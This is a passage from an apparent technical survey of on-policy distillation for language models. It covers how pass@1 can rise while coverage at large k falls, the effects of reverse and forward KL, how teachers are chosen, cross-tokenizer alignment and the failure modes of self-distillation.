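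| Programming | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after RL on programming | 52.3 | 70.1 |
| Facts | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B after RL against false claims | 29.1 | 38.0 |
| Facts | Qwen3-1.7B | SESA-8B, a search agent | 29.1 | 37.6 |

Pass@1 rose in all eight pairs. At the largest number of attempts, pass@K rose in five pairs and fell in three. The three students whose pass@K fell had still gained 7.8, 5.1 and 15.3 points in pass@1, so measuring only single attempts would have missed the decline. For the first pair, pass@1,024 on AIME 2024 alone fell by 16.7 points, or five problems out of 30.

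The gains can also grow with the number of attempts. On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, the student with the RL-trained programming teacher gained 2.3 points at one attempt and 18.8 at 512. The two students in the factual tests gained about one point at one attempt but more than eight at 1,024.

All three losses are in mathematics, but the cause may be the student model rather than the subject. All five pairs that gained coverage, including the one in mathematics, had Qwen3-1.7B as the student, while the losses came from two other students. The experiment tests only Qwen3-1.7B on programming and facts, so it can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the student. Losses can also occur in programming. Ge and colleagues mention another group's experiment in which a distilled student did better on MBPP+ with one attempt but worse with 16.

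Both patterns appeared early. With the Skywork teacher, the student's pass@1 on AIME 2026 had risen 3.1 points by step 80, and its pass@1,024 had fallen 10 points. Stopping the run a little sooner would probably not have avoided the drop in pass@1,024.

### How pass@1 can rise while coverage falls

If the chance of solving a problem in one attempt goes up, so does the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts (pass@k), for every k. Average pass@k over a set of problems can therefore rise at one k and fall at another only if some problems become easier and others harder.

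Suppose a test has two problems, and distillation raises the student's success rate on problem A from 0.5 to 0.7 but lowers it on problem B from 0.02 to 0.005.

| Attempts | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.005 | 0.26 → 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.18 → 0.05 | 0.59 → 0.52 |
| 100 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.87 → 0.39 | 0.93 → 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

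With one attempt, the large gain on problem A outweighs the small loss on problem B. With 100 attempts, the student was already certain to solve problem A, so the gain there doesn't help, while its score on problem B falls by more than half. With 1,000 attempts, the difference nearly disappears. The student can still solve problem B, but it needs about four times as many attempts.

For a small change in a success rate $p$, the change in pass@K is about $K(1-p)^{K-1}$ times as large. This factor gives more weight to hard problems as $K$ grows. Ge and colleagues use it to derive a condition that guarantees a reversal. Let $G$ be the average gain in success rate over the whole test, counting only problems that improved, and $L$ the average loss, counting only problems that got worse. If every improved problem started at a success rate of at least $p_+$ and every worsened one at no more than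 $p_-$, with $p_-$ below $p_+$, then pass@1 rises and pass@K falls whenever

$$1 < \frac{G}{L} < \left(\frac{1-p_-}{1-p_+}\right)^{K-1}$$

In the example, $G$ is 0.1 and $L$ is 0.0075, so $G/L$ is about 13.3. The fraction in brackets is 0.98/0.5, or 1.96. Its fourth power is 14.8, which exceeds $G/L$, so the condition guarantees a reversal from five attempts onwards. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the averages already cross at four attempts.

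### Why a better teacher doesn't prevent it

If a student copied its teacher perfectly, and the teacher were more accurate on every problem, the student would become more likely to solve each problem, however many attempts it had. But training stops before the student matches the teacher, and the student's success rates can fall during training.

Ge and colleagues prove this with two problems that each have three possible answers. On the easier problem, the student gives the right answer 30% of the time and the teacher 50%. On the harder one, their probabilities are as follows.

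| | Right answer | Common wrong answer | Rare wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.100 |
| Teacher | 0.002 | 0.997 | 0.001 |
| Reverse KL's push on the logit | +0.001 | +0.42 | −0.42 |

The teacher is twice as likely as the student to give the right answer and much less likely to give the rare wrong answer. Reverse KL corrects the second difference first because it weights each answer's update by the student's probability of giving it. Almost all the probability taken from the rare wrong answer goes to the common wrong answer. The right answer's logit rises slightly, but the common wrong answer's logit rises so much more that the right answer's probability falls.

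After one update, the student's success rate rises from 30% to 30.6% on the easier problem and falls from 0.100% to 0.097% on the harder one. Average pass@1 rises from 15.1% to 15.3%, while average pass@1,024 falls from 82.1% to 81.4%. The reverse KL, which the training minimizes, falls on both problems, so the training looks healthy by that measure.

The result depends on how the teacher divides probability between wrong answers, as well as on how often it is right. If the teacher still gave the right answer with probability 0.002 but divided the rest between the wrong answers in the same proportions as the student, the student's success rate would rise. Two teachers with identical accuracy can therefore move a student's success rate in opposite directions. This example is constructed, so it doesn't show that the real losses happened for the same reason. In practice, a teacher may also have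 lower coverage than its student on some problems, especially if the teacher was itself trained with RLVR.

### Choosing a teacher for a given number of attempts

Accuracy isn't enough to choose a teacher, so Ge and colleagues propose the Teacher Advantage Score (TAS@K), which compares two candidate teachers before distillation.

1. The student writes a number of answers to each problem, and a checker marks them. This gives an estimated success rate $\hat p$.
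2. Both teachers read every answer. The program takes teacher A's average log-probability per token and subtracts teacher B's.
3. For each problem, it averages this difference over the right answers, averages it over the wrong answers, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result, $\hat A$, is positive if teacher A favours right answers over wrong ones more strongly than teacher B does.
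4. It multiplies $\hat A$ by $K\hat p(1-\hat p)^K$ and averages over all problems. A positive total favours teacher A.

The weight in step 4 makes the score depend on the number of attempts, $K$. At $K = 1$, a problem the student solves 10% of the time counts about nine times as much as one it solves 1% of the time. At $K = 100$, the harder problem counts about 1,400 times as much as the easier one, so the preferred teacher can change with $K$.

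The score correctly predicted which teacher's student would have the higher pass@K in 148 of 177 comparisons (83.6%). That is useful for a test that needs no training, but the comparisons aren't independent because they come from only four pairs of teachers, measured on different benchmarks and at different values of $K$.

The score leaves out the problems that matter most for coverage. If all the student's answers to a problem are wrong, the teachers have no right answers to favour, and the problem contributes zero. Only 213 of 800 factual questions gave any signal. The score also only ranks the two teachers against each other, so both could still leave the student with lower coverage than it started with.

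### Does a distilled student solve anything new?

An average score can hide newly solved problems if the student stops solving others, so some researchers have looked at each problem separately. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, trained the R1-distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with two teachers and collected 256 answers to each of the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. If only the distilled student solved a problem, they sampled another 768 answers from the starting student. They also read the solutions to exclude correct answers reached through invalid reasoning.

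After this check, no problem remained that only a distilled student could solve. The starting student had solved 73 problems, and the two distilled students had solved 65 and 63. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, distillation still raised success rates on 90.6% of the problems the starting student could solve, and the average gain across all of those problems was 22.6 points.

The finding that nothing new appeared is fairly convincing, but the drop from 73 to 65 or 63 is less so, because only the starting student got extra attempts. With 768 more answers, the distilled students might have solved some of the missing problems. Both teachers were also trained by reinforcement learning from the same model that served as the student. If Yue and colleagues are right about RLVR, these teachers had little new to pass on. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a different kind of teacher could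 extend coverage.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) describes distillation from a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, into three Qwen3 students, with and without a long reasoning phase before the answer. Before distillation, students that used the reasoning phase learned its format from either short external solutions or the teacher's own solutions. The figures below are the percentages of problems solved at least once in 48 attempts, or in 32 attempts on one of the three benchmarks.

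| Student | No reasoning phase | Reasoning, after external solutions | Reasoning, after teacher's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 73.6 → 79.1 | 76.8 → 85.5 | 74.8 → 88.3 |
| 1.7B | 64.6 → 72.5 | 66.4 → 62.8 | 51.7 → 61.9 |
| 0.6B | 51.2 → 59.3 | 59.1 → 52.1 | 39.9 → 47.4 |

Coverage rose by 5 to 14 points in seven of the nine cases, so the paper's conclusion that the range of problems a student can reach barely changes seems too pessimistic. On AIME 2026, the 4-billion-parameter student could solve 12 problems before training on external solutions and 21 after. But some of the other gains came from students learning to write their answers in a form the checker could find. The starting students might also have reached many of the new problems with more tries, since 48 attempts are far fewer than 1,024.

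The paper also reports that a distilled student's pass@1 did not exceed its starting coverage in any of 27 comparisons. This is true but is weak evidence about whether coverage grew. Coverage rose for Qwen's distilled model even though its pass@1 on AIME 2024 (74.4) was also lower than the starting checkpoint's pass@64 (90.0).

In the two cases where coverage fell, the students often failed to finish their responses. Early in training, they stopped closing their reasoning phase and wrote until they reached the length limit. On problems that the students answered both before and after distillation, they were right more often after it. The correct value also appeared in many of the unfinished responses. So a fall in pass@k doesn't always mean that a student has become worse at reasoning.

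The best evidence for a new ability comes from Tang and Yang, who built an artificial task to control what each model knew. Each "fact" was a table of 100 random entries that mapped each pair of digits to a third digit. The student learned 20 tables and how to apply them in a chain, using each result in the next step. It had not learned branching calculations, which require finishing separate branches, remembering their results and combining them later. One teacher had learned branching calculations, and another had learned five extra tables.

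On-policy distillation with reverse KL taught the branching skill well, based on average results for four students from three model families. On branching structures that appeared in neither the teacher's training nor the distillation, the students were right 79.1% of the time, compared with 0.7% when the teacher was a copy of the student. With 32 attempts, they solved 88.1%. The students learned little from the extra tables, correctly answering 13.1% of direct questions about them and 0.5% of chains that used only those tables.

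This is strong evidence that a student can learn to combine what it knows in ways it almost never managed before, but it doesn't quite prove that the skill was absent. If the starting student solved each branching problem in 0.7% of samples, it would have solved nearly all of them at least once given 1,000 attempts at each.

The failure to learn facts also seems to conflict with Ge and colleagues' factual tests, where coverage rose by more than eight points. A possible explanation is that distillation makes the student slightly more likely to produce a fact it had forgotten or barely knew. If the chance of the right answer rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, pass@1 hardly changes, but the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from 1% to 64%.

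### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Most of these results make sense if on-policy distillation mainly changes how often a student writes things it could already write. Reverse KL is slow to teach tokens to which the student assigns low probability, whereas a teacher's text can contain steps the student would almost never generate.

Suppose a solution needs an unusual step, and the teacher gives the key token in that step a probability of 0.5 while the student gives it one in a million. About half of the teacher's traces contain the token, so trace SFT raises its logit with an average gradient of 0.5. On-policy distillation with reverse KL over the full vocabulary raises it with a gradient of about 0.000014, which is some 36,000 times smaller.

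Strauss and colleagues prove that this difference affects training time. If the student starts with probability $p_0$ for a token, training with forward KL takes on the order of $\log(1/p_0)$ updates to bring it close to the teacher's probability. With reverse KL, the minimum number of updates grows as a power of $1/p_0$, apart from a logarithmic factor. But the exponent shrinks as the vocabulary grows, and for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens it is only about 1/13, so the theorem guarantees very little for real models. Their experiment with new Python functions, described earlier, is better evidence. In it, a student trained with an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL learned the new function names about as fast as one trained with forward KL alone.

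The starting student also assigns high probability to the texts that distilled students write. In one of Ge and colleagues' mathematics pairs, it gave the distilled student's answers a higher probability than its own. On one problem about the number of digits in a large product, successes rose from 221 to 893 out of 1,024 attempts, and both versions of the student began with the same factorisation. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a suitable teacher improved its student even when the teacher couldn't solve any of the training problems, so the student can't have been copying correct solutions.

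All this suggests that trace SFT should extend coverage more than on-policy distillation does, but few researchers have compared the two directly. The closest comparison is *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026), which trained small Llama and Qwen students on either student-written or teacher-written text, with either forward or reverse KL, and kept the other settings the same. Forward KL produced larger gains in pass@k than reverse KL, and the direction of the KL had a clearer effect on coverage than who wrote the text. The off-policy students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, so this wasn't ordinary trace SFT. Still, the result suggests that some of trace SFT's advantage comes from the forward KL it implicitly uses, and that on-policy distillation could have the same advantage if it used forward KL too.

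Tang and Yang found something similar with their artificial facts. Replacing reverse KL with forward KL restored much of the transfer, whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. Student-written text mainly helped with multi-step calculations.

Piskorz and colleagues' experiments found one advantage to training on student-written text. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, students trained on their own text did better on versions of the task that were harder than those they had trained on. The advantage appeared with both directions of KL but didn't reliably last through later RLVR.

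*RL Starts before RL* (2026) gives a reason not to expect too much from forward KL. It compares two students trained on-policy, one with forward KL and the other with reverse KL. Both had a pass@1 of about 48% and a pass@64 of 92.68%. The forward-KL student had much higher entropy at words associated with reasoning (0.95 compared with 0.63), so a student's output can become more varied without the student solving more problems.

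### Diversity fixes at large k

Zucchet and Linderman showed that reverse KL lowers a student's entropy, and several methods try to prevent this. The best known, entropy-aware distillation by Jin and colleagues, adds forward KL at tokens where the teacher spreads its probability widely, often points where a solution could reasonably go in several directions. Elsewhere, the method keeps reverse KL, so the student still learns to avoid bad tokens.

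Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, their method raised pass@8 over six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 2.4 points for one with 1.7 billion and 5.1 points for one with 4 billion. But pass@8 is a poor measure of rare successes. If a student's success rate on a problem rises from 10% to 20%, its pass@8 rises from 57% to 83%, while its pass@1,024 is practically 100% before and after.

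Ge and colleagues compared five methods with up to 1,024 attempts, using the mathematics pair that had lost the most coverage. The methods were ordinary on-policy distillation, entropy-aware distillation, pure forward KL, the method of Yang and colleagues that gives the teacher's reward extra weight, and Direct-OPD, which trains on the difference between a teacher before and after reinforcement learning. All five raised pass@1 on all four benchmarks, but at 1,024 attempts several, including entropy-aware distillation, fell below the starting student. Entropy-aware distillation may preserve more variety than ordinary distillation, but it doesn't guarantee that a student keeps its coverage.

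Self-distillation has a related problem when the teacher is a copy of the student that sees one of the student's own correct answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) illustrates it with 100 possible actions, of which two separate groups of 25 earn a reward. The student is slightly more likely to choose one group at first, so more of its correct examples come from that group. The teacher then favours similar actions, and the student moves further towards them until it stops choosing the other group. A KL penalty towards the original model didn't prevent this at any strength tested, whereas GRPO with such a penalty kept both groups.

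Language models showed the same tendency. According to Song and Zheng, the self-distilled students in that study had a competitive pass@1 but a lower pass@16 than students trained with GRPO. The difference shrank but did not disappear when the teacher was given several correct answers instead of one.

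## Which teachers can a student learn from?

A student learns most from a teacher that reasons in a similar way and has had useful training that the student hasn't. Some teachers with higher benchmark scores than their students bring no improvement, and one made its student worse. The teacher also normally has to split text into the same tokens as the student, and it has to supply probabilities for text the student wrote, which closed models generally don't do. A developer without a suitable teacher can use a copy of the student that has seen the solution. This can work well in short training runs, but longer ones can collapse.

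### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained the same students with different teachers to find out what makes distillation fail. Most runs used DAPO-Math-17K, which has about 17,000 mathematics problems. The student generated four answers to each problem, each up to 7,168 tokens long, and trained with reverse KL over its 16 most likely tokens. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaged over 16 answers per problem.

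In the table below, the R1-distilled models are Qwen models that DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned on text generated by R1. Reinforcement learning turned the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model into JustRL-1.5B and the 7-billion-parameter one into Skywork-OR1-Math-7B.

| Student | Teacher | Did the teacher have extra RL? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 1.5B | R1-distilled 7B | No | No improvement |
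| R1-distilled 1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | Yes | More than 80% of the gap to the teacher closed |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | Yes | Large gain |
| R1-distilled 7B | R1-distilled 14B | No | Little improvement |
| R1-distilled 7B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | Yes | Clear improvement |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | No | Small gain |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after RL on mathematics | Yes | Much larger gain |

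In the top two rows, the R1-distilled 7B model is slightly better at mathematics than JustRL-1.5B and almost five times as large, but only JustRL-1.5B improved the student. Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher needs capabilities the student hasn't already seen in training. When two models learn from the same data by the same recipe, the larger one may score higher only because it fits the data better, which leaves the smaller one little to learn from it.

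Their other condition is that teacher and student have compatible thinking patterns, meaning that both assign high probability to similar tokens at the same point in an answer. To test this, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately with two teachers that had roughly comparable scores, the post-trained Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode and a Qwen3-4B-Base they had trained with GRPO. The GRPO teacher agreed more with the student at the start and produced the more accurate student. Agreement later became about equal for the two pairs, but the difference in accuracy remained.

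Some of the GRPO teacher's advantage in this test may come from its familiarity with the problems, because Li and colleagues had trained it on DAPO-Math-17K, the same problems they used for distillation. They show elsewhere in the paper that distilling on a teacher's own training problems helps this pair.

The evidence that a teacher needs capabilities new to the student is stronger, since it holds for several teacher-student pairs, but the condition can't be as strict as it sounds. The Qwen team's 8-billion-parameter student had already trained on teacher outputs and still gained a lot from on-policy distillation, so training on a teacher's text doesn't mean that a student has learned what the teacher can do. In Ge and colleagues' programming test, Qwen3-1.7B also improved with Qwen3-8B as its teacher, although both came from the same pipeline. Li and colleagues tested only mathematics,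 so programming may differ.

### Reverse distillation

Li and colleagues then used JustRL-1.5B as the student and the R1-distilled 1.5B model, its version from before reinforcement learning, as the teacher. The student's accuracy fell almost exactly to that earlier model's level.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the R1-distilled 7B model as the teacher. Even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student, the student's accuracy fell along nearly the same curve as with the 1.5B teacher, and to the same level. They infer that the two teachers give nearly identical probabilities on the text this student writes.

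The student's size and way of reasoning could also explain the result. DeepSeek-AI's R1-distilled 1.5B model shows how accurate a model of that size is when it imitates R1's reasoning. A 1.5B student that imitates the 7B model learns the same way of reasoning with the same limited capacity, so it could reach the same accuracy even if the two teachers' probabilities differed. Comparing the teachers' probabilities on the same rollouts would distinguish between the explanations.

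In both cases, distillation moved the student towards the teacher's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was better. Pipelines that restore lost skills from an earlier checkpoint therefore need carefully chosen prompts. This finding also makes it less surprising that smaller teachers can improve larger students, as Yu and colleagues' mathematics specialist did.

### What happens during successful runs

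To see how good and bad runs differ token by token, Li and colleagues tracked the overlap ratio. At each position they listed the $k$ most likely tokens for the student, $S_p$, and for the teacher, $S_q$, and computed the shared fraction:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|S_p \cap S_q|}{k}$$

With $k = 16$ and JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the ratio of shared tokens rose from about 72% to over 91%, and the two models' entropies moved closer together. With the R1-distilled 7B model as the teacher, neither measure improved much.

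Li and colleagues then changed which tokens the loss covered. Training only on tokens that both the student and the teacher ranked highly worked almost as well as training on all 16 of the student's top tokens. Training only on tokens that just one of them ranked highly worked much worse. The researchers describe a self-reinforcing process in which the student moves probability onto shared tokens that the teacher prefers, which pushes other tokens out of the student's top 16.

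The shared tokens held 97–99% of each model's probability throughout training. Tokens that joined the shared list during the run must therefore have carried very little probability, and most of the learning must have come from shifting probability among tokens that were already likely under both models. A rising overlap ratio is a useful sign of this shift, but it probably isn't the cause of the improvement.

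A low loss is a less useful sign that a student can learn from a teacher. The failing run started with a much smaller loss than the successful one, and its gradients stayed small. The student already wrote much as this teacher would, so it had little to learn.

The failing teacher, the R1-distilled 7B model, still usually scored correct answers above wrong ones. Li and colleagues averaged each teacher's sampled-token scores over complete answers and found that a correct answer outscored a wrong one 75% of the time for the 7B model and 73% for JustRL-1.5B. They suggest that the 7B model's scores at different tokens pull the student's weights in different directions and partly cancel, but they haven't tested this. Developers therefore can't choose a teacher just by checking that it scores correct answers higher. The best choice can also depend on how many attempts the student will get.

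### Remedies for a poor match

One remedy is a cold start. Li and colleagues had the teacher, Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode, answer 200,000 mathematics problems, removed unfinished and repetitive answers, and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the rest. They then ran on-policy distillation with the same teacher on about 30,000 other problems. This student started distillation with a much higher overlap ratio, trained more smoothly and finished with higher accuracy than one trained with on-policy distillation alone.

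The cold start also gave the student a lot of extra training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better agreement with the teacher. The result still supports the Qwen team's choice to train on teacher-written text before student-written text.

The other remedy is to use prompts like those in the teacher's post-training. The teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was trained on problems followed by a request to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. When Li and colleagues kept the same problems but replaced DAPO's usual instructions with that wording, the student closed about 85% of the gap to its teacher, up from about 80%.

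Li and colleagues also compared problems from the teacher's training set with similar problems from another dataset, after removing near-duplicates. Training on the teacher's own problems gave the student higher accuracy but much lower entropy, so they recommend mixing in other problems. The teacher's problems also produced a lower overlap ratio, though the shared tokens held more of the student's probability. Choosing problems by overlap ratio alone would therefore have favored the less accurate run.

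Only the cold start repaired teacher-student pairs that had been failing. Li and colleagues tested the prompt changes on pairs that already worked. Neither remedy can help if the student has nothing new to learn from the teacher.

### How long can the answers be?

A suitable teacher can also become less useful as the student's answer gets longer. Li and colleagues trained the R1-distilled 1.5B student for 200 steps at six maximum answer lengths, with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher. Limits of 500 and 1,000 tokens gave too little feedback per answer, and 3,000 and 7,000 worked best. At 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, the overlap ratio dropped sharply late in training. In the 15,000-token run, the student's predictions became erratic first at the ends of answers, then progressively closer to the beginning.

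They also had a teacher take over partly written answers. After 1,000 tokens of student text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 the lead was only 2 points. All of these answers ran past 16,000 tokens, so the student had probably gone wrong in many of them, and a teacher that takes over late has less of the answer left to write. In Zhang and colleagues' mathematics runs, students trained well on complete answers averaging about 9,500 tokens, so the collapse isn't inevitable.

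### Teachers with a different vocabulary

A student could gain new capabilities from a teacher in another model family, but different families often split text into different tokens. If the student generates "120" as one token and the teacher's vocabulary splits it into "1", "2" and "0", the teacher has no probability for that token.

*Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* describes a way to line up the two versions.

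1. The software turns the student's answer back into plain text and splits it into the teacher's tokens.
2. It takes one token from each sequence and compares the two pieces of text. If one piece is shorter, the software adds the next token from that sequence.
3. When the pieces match, they form a chunk. The software starts the next chunk from there.
4. It adds up the teacher's log-probabilities within each chunk and shares the total among the student's tokens.

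With $T$ for the teacher's total in a chunk, $S$ for the student's total and $p_i$ for the student's probability for its token $i$, the score for that token is

$$a_i = \left(\frac{T}{S} - 1\right)\log p_i$$

If the chunk contains one token from each model, the formula gives the ordinary sampled-token score. In an example from the paper, a Qwen teacher gave "1", "2" and "0" log-probabilities of −1.81, −1.26 and −4.04, or about −7.12 in total. The Llama student gave its single token "120" a log-probability of −9.21, so the token's score was +2.09. In another chunk, the teacher had one token and the student had two. The teacher's log-probability was −15.91 and the student's total was −14.58, so the student's two tokens received scores of −0.63 and −0.70.

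The method loses detail inside chunks that contain several student tokens. Suppose a student writes two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for a total log-probability of −2.41, and the teacher's total is −4.82. The scores are then −0.11 and −2.30. Nearly all the penalty goes to the token with the lower student probability, even if the other token caused the teacher's low total. The teacher also scores only what the student wrote, so the student learns nothing about the alternatives. A model can often write the same text with several sequences of tokens, and the total counts only one of them.

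Earlier methods involve other compromises. ULD and MultiLevelOT calculate how much probability would have to move between the two models' vocabularies for their predictions to match. ALM compares the probabilities of whole chunks of text, and BLD adds a decoder that predicts individual bytes. Most of these methods were designed for fixed text.

In tests with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the student, the chunk method raised the student's average over six benchmarks from 35.1 to 40.7, while ALM reached 35.7. On GPQA-Diamond, one of the six, the student's score rose from 1.5% to 7.6%. Guessing on its four-choice questions should give 25%, so many of the student's answers were probably in a form the checker couldn't parse. Without that benchmark, the average gain is still about 5.5 points. ALM trained on fixed text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of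 the alignment method from the effect of training on student-written text.

In a second test, the teacher was DeepSeek-R1 and the student was the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek-AI had fine-tuned on R1's text. The student's average score rose from 48.8 to 52.0, so it also learned from a teacher whose text it had already been trained on.

The paper also claims that a different vocabulary doesn't weaken distillation, because a Qwen student with a Qwen teacher gained 5.5 points, almost the same as the Llama student. But the Llama student had more room to improve, since it started at 35.1 and the Qwen student at 52.6. The method clearly works, but it is still unknown how much, if at all, the vocabulary mismatch weakens it.

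### Teachers that return only text

Companies that sell access to closed models generally return the model's text, sometimes with probabilities for the tokens the model wrote. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for the tokens the student wrote. If a service gave probabilities only for the next token after a prefix, scoring a 4,000-token answer would take 4,000 requests, and the teacher would read about 8 million tokens in total.

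Li and colleagues found that scoring only the sampled token worked about as well as scoring the student's top 4, 16 or 64 tokens, so a service would not need to reveal its full probabilities. But most closed models don't provide even this one score per token.

Black-box versions of the method need only the teacher's text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate model, called a discriminator, to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's. The discriminator's score is the student's reward, and the discriminator keeps training as the student improves. The student still learns from its own attempts, but it gets one score for a whole answer, as in reinforcement learning. Because the score comes from a neural network, the student may learn to exploit it.

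A closed teacher could also rewrite the student's answers, as in Jiang and colleagues' method, and the student could train on the rewritten text. Unlike their version, this would not use the teacher's probabilities.

Closed-model developers also restrict what customers may do with the text their models generate. In a memo quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, OpenAI accepts that distillation has legitimate uses but forbids using its outputs to build imitation frontier models. According to CNAS (2026), a US think tank, OpenAI also offers business customers tools for distilling its models into custom versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

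The Frontier Model Forum considers extracting a model's written reasoning one of the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. If a developer hides this reasoning, a student can learn only from the final answers, and a discriminator has no teacher reasoning to compare with the student's.

### The student as its own teacher

On-policy self-distillation assumes that understanding a given solution is easier than finding one, so a copy of the student that has seen a verified solution can act as its teacher. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for mathematics. The student sees only the problem. The teacher's prompt also contains the solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, but the teacher only computes probabilities for the text the student writes.

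With $x$ for the problem, $y^*$ for the solution, $\theta$ for the student's current weights and $\theta_0$ for its weights before training, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|} D\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, y^*, y_{<n})\ \|\ p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

This is GKD with λ = 1 and the solution added to the teacher's prompt. The teacher's weights stay fixed at their starting values because Zhao and colleagues found that this makes training more stable. In Li and colleagues' terms, the two models' thinking patterns should be compatible, and the solution provides the new information.

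Zhao and colleagues used forward KL and LoRA to train three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The figures below are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with 12 answers per problem.

| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, peak | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| Self-distillation, best checkpoint for each test | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
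| Self-distillation, best single checkpoint | 42.5 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| Self-distillation, after 100 steps | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |

Self-distillation clearly beat trace SFT on the same data. Zhao and colleagues attribute SFT's worse results to the concise style of the training solutions, which made the models reason less at test time.

The comparison with GRPO is less clear. The paper's main averages use the best checkpoint for each test, so no single model achieved them. With one checkpoint for all three tests, self-distillation and GRPO are practically tied for the two larger models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did much better with self-distillation, but within 100 steps of its GRPO run, more than half of the batches contained only groups whose answers all got the same reward, and those batches gave no gradient. A harder or better-filtered set of problems might have made GRPO more competitive.

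The paper's claimed reduction in tokens has changed between versions. Earlier versions gave 4 to 8 times and 8 to 12 times, while the latest gives no multiple and claims only significantly better token efficiency. In the latest experiments, self-distillation used one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each. GRPO's total token limit per problem was therefore 125 times as high, though many of its answers would have ended before reaching 16,000 tokens.

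The student wrote these short training answers in non-thinking mode, but in the tests it reasoned in thinking mode for up to 38,912 tokens. It therefore improved without feedback on the kind of text it wrote at test time, which raises a question about exposure bias. Increasing the training limit to 4,096 tokens brought no consistent benefit.

### How self-distillation fails

Training for more than 100 steps can make accuracy collapse. One cause seems to be that the teacher and student disagree most about style. For the smallest model, the average KL was 0.85 on words such as "wait", "maybe" and "so", compared with 0.14 on mathematical words. Zhao and colleagues therefore limit how much any vocabulary entry can add to the loss at each position, with $q$ for the teacher, $p$ for the student and $\tau$ for the cap:

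$$\sum_v \min\left(q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)},\ \tau\right)$$

An entry above the cap adds a constant to the loss, so it no longer contributes to the gradient. In tests with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the cap prevented the drop in accuracy on AIME 2024 within the usual 100 steps.

The better choice of divergence also varies between studies. On AIME 2025, the same model's score rose from 36.7 to 43.9 after 50 steps with forward KL, but only to 37.5 with reverse KL. By step 100, the reverse-KL score had fallen to 35.0, below where it started. *CRISP* found the opposite, that forward KL caused the collapse, so a developer can't assume either direction will work on a new task.

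A teacher that has seen the solution can also reward guesses. Suppose a solution starts by trying x = 7, which its writer found after testing several values. The teacher gives "7" a high probability because 7 appears in the solution. The student learns to write "7" without testing anything, which won't help on the next problem. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that self-distillation can also reduce the variety of the student's outputs when the teacher sees the student's own correct answers.

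The model also has to understand the solution. Zhao and colleagues warn that if a problem is too hard for the model, the teacher can't give useful guidance even with the answer in its prompt. They suggest raising the difficulty gradually as the model improves, but haven't tested this. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters.

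## Can a student surpass its teacher?

A student can score higher than its teacher, but ordinary on-policy distillation doesn't train it to do so. The loss is lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly, and in practice students finish close to their teachers' scores, even when the student is the larger model. To surpass the teacher reliably, researchers change the training objective. Some add a reward from a checker. Others amplify the changes that reinforcement learning made to the teacher, or use such changes in a small model to train a larger one. These students have beaten their teachers, often by only a few points. The measured gains are in pass@1, and there is little evidence that coverage also grows.

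### The teacher is the optimum

At a given prefix, the best possible student $p$ has the same probabilities as the teacher $q$, because only then is the divergence zero:

$$\arg\min_{p}\ \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = q$$

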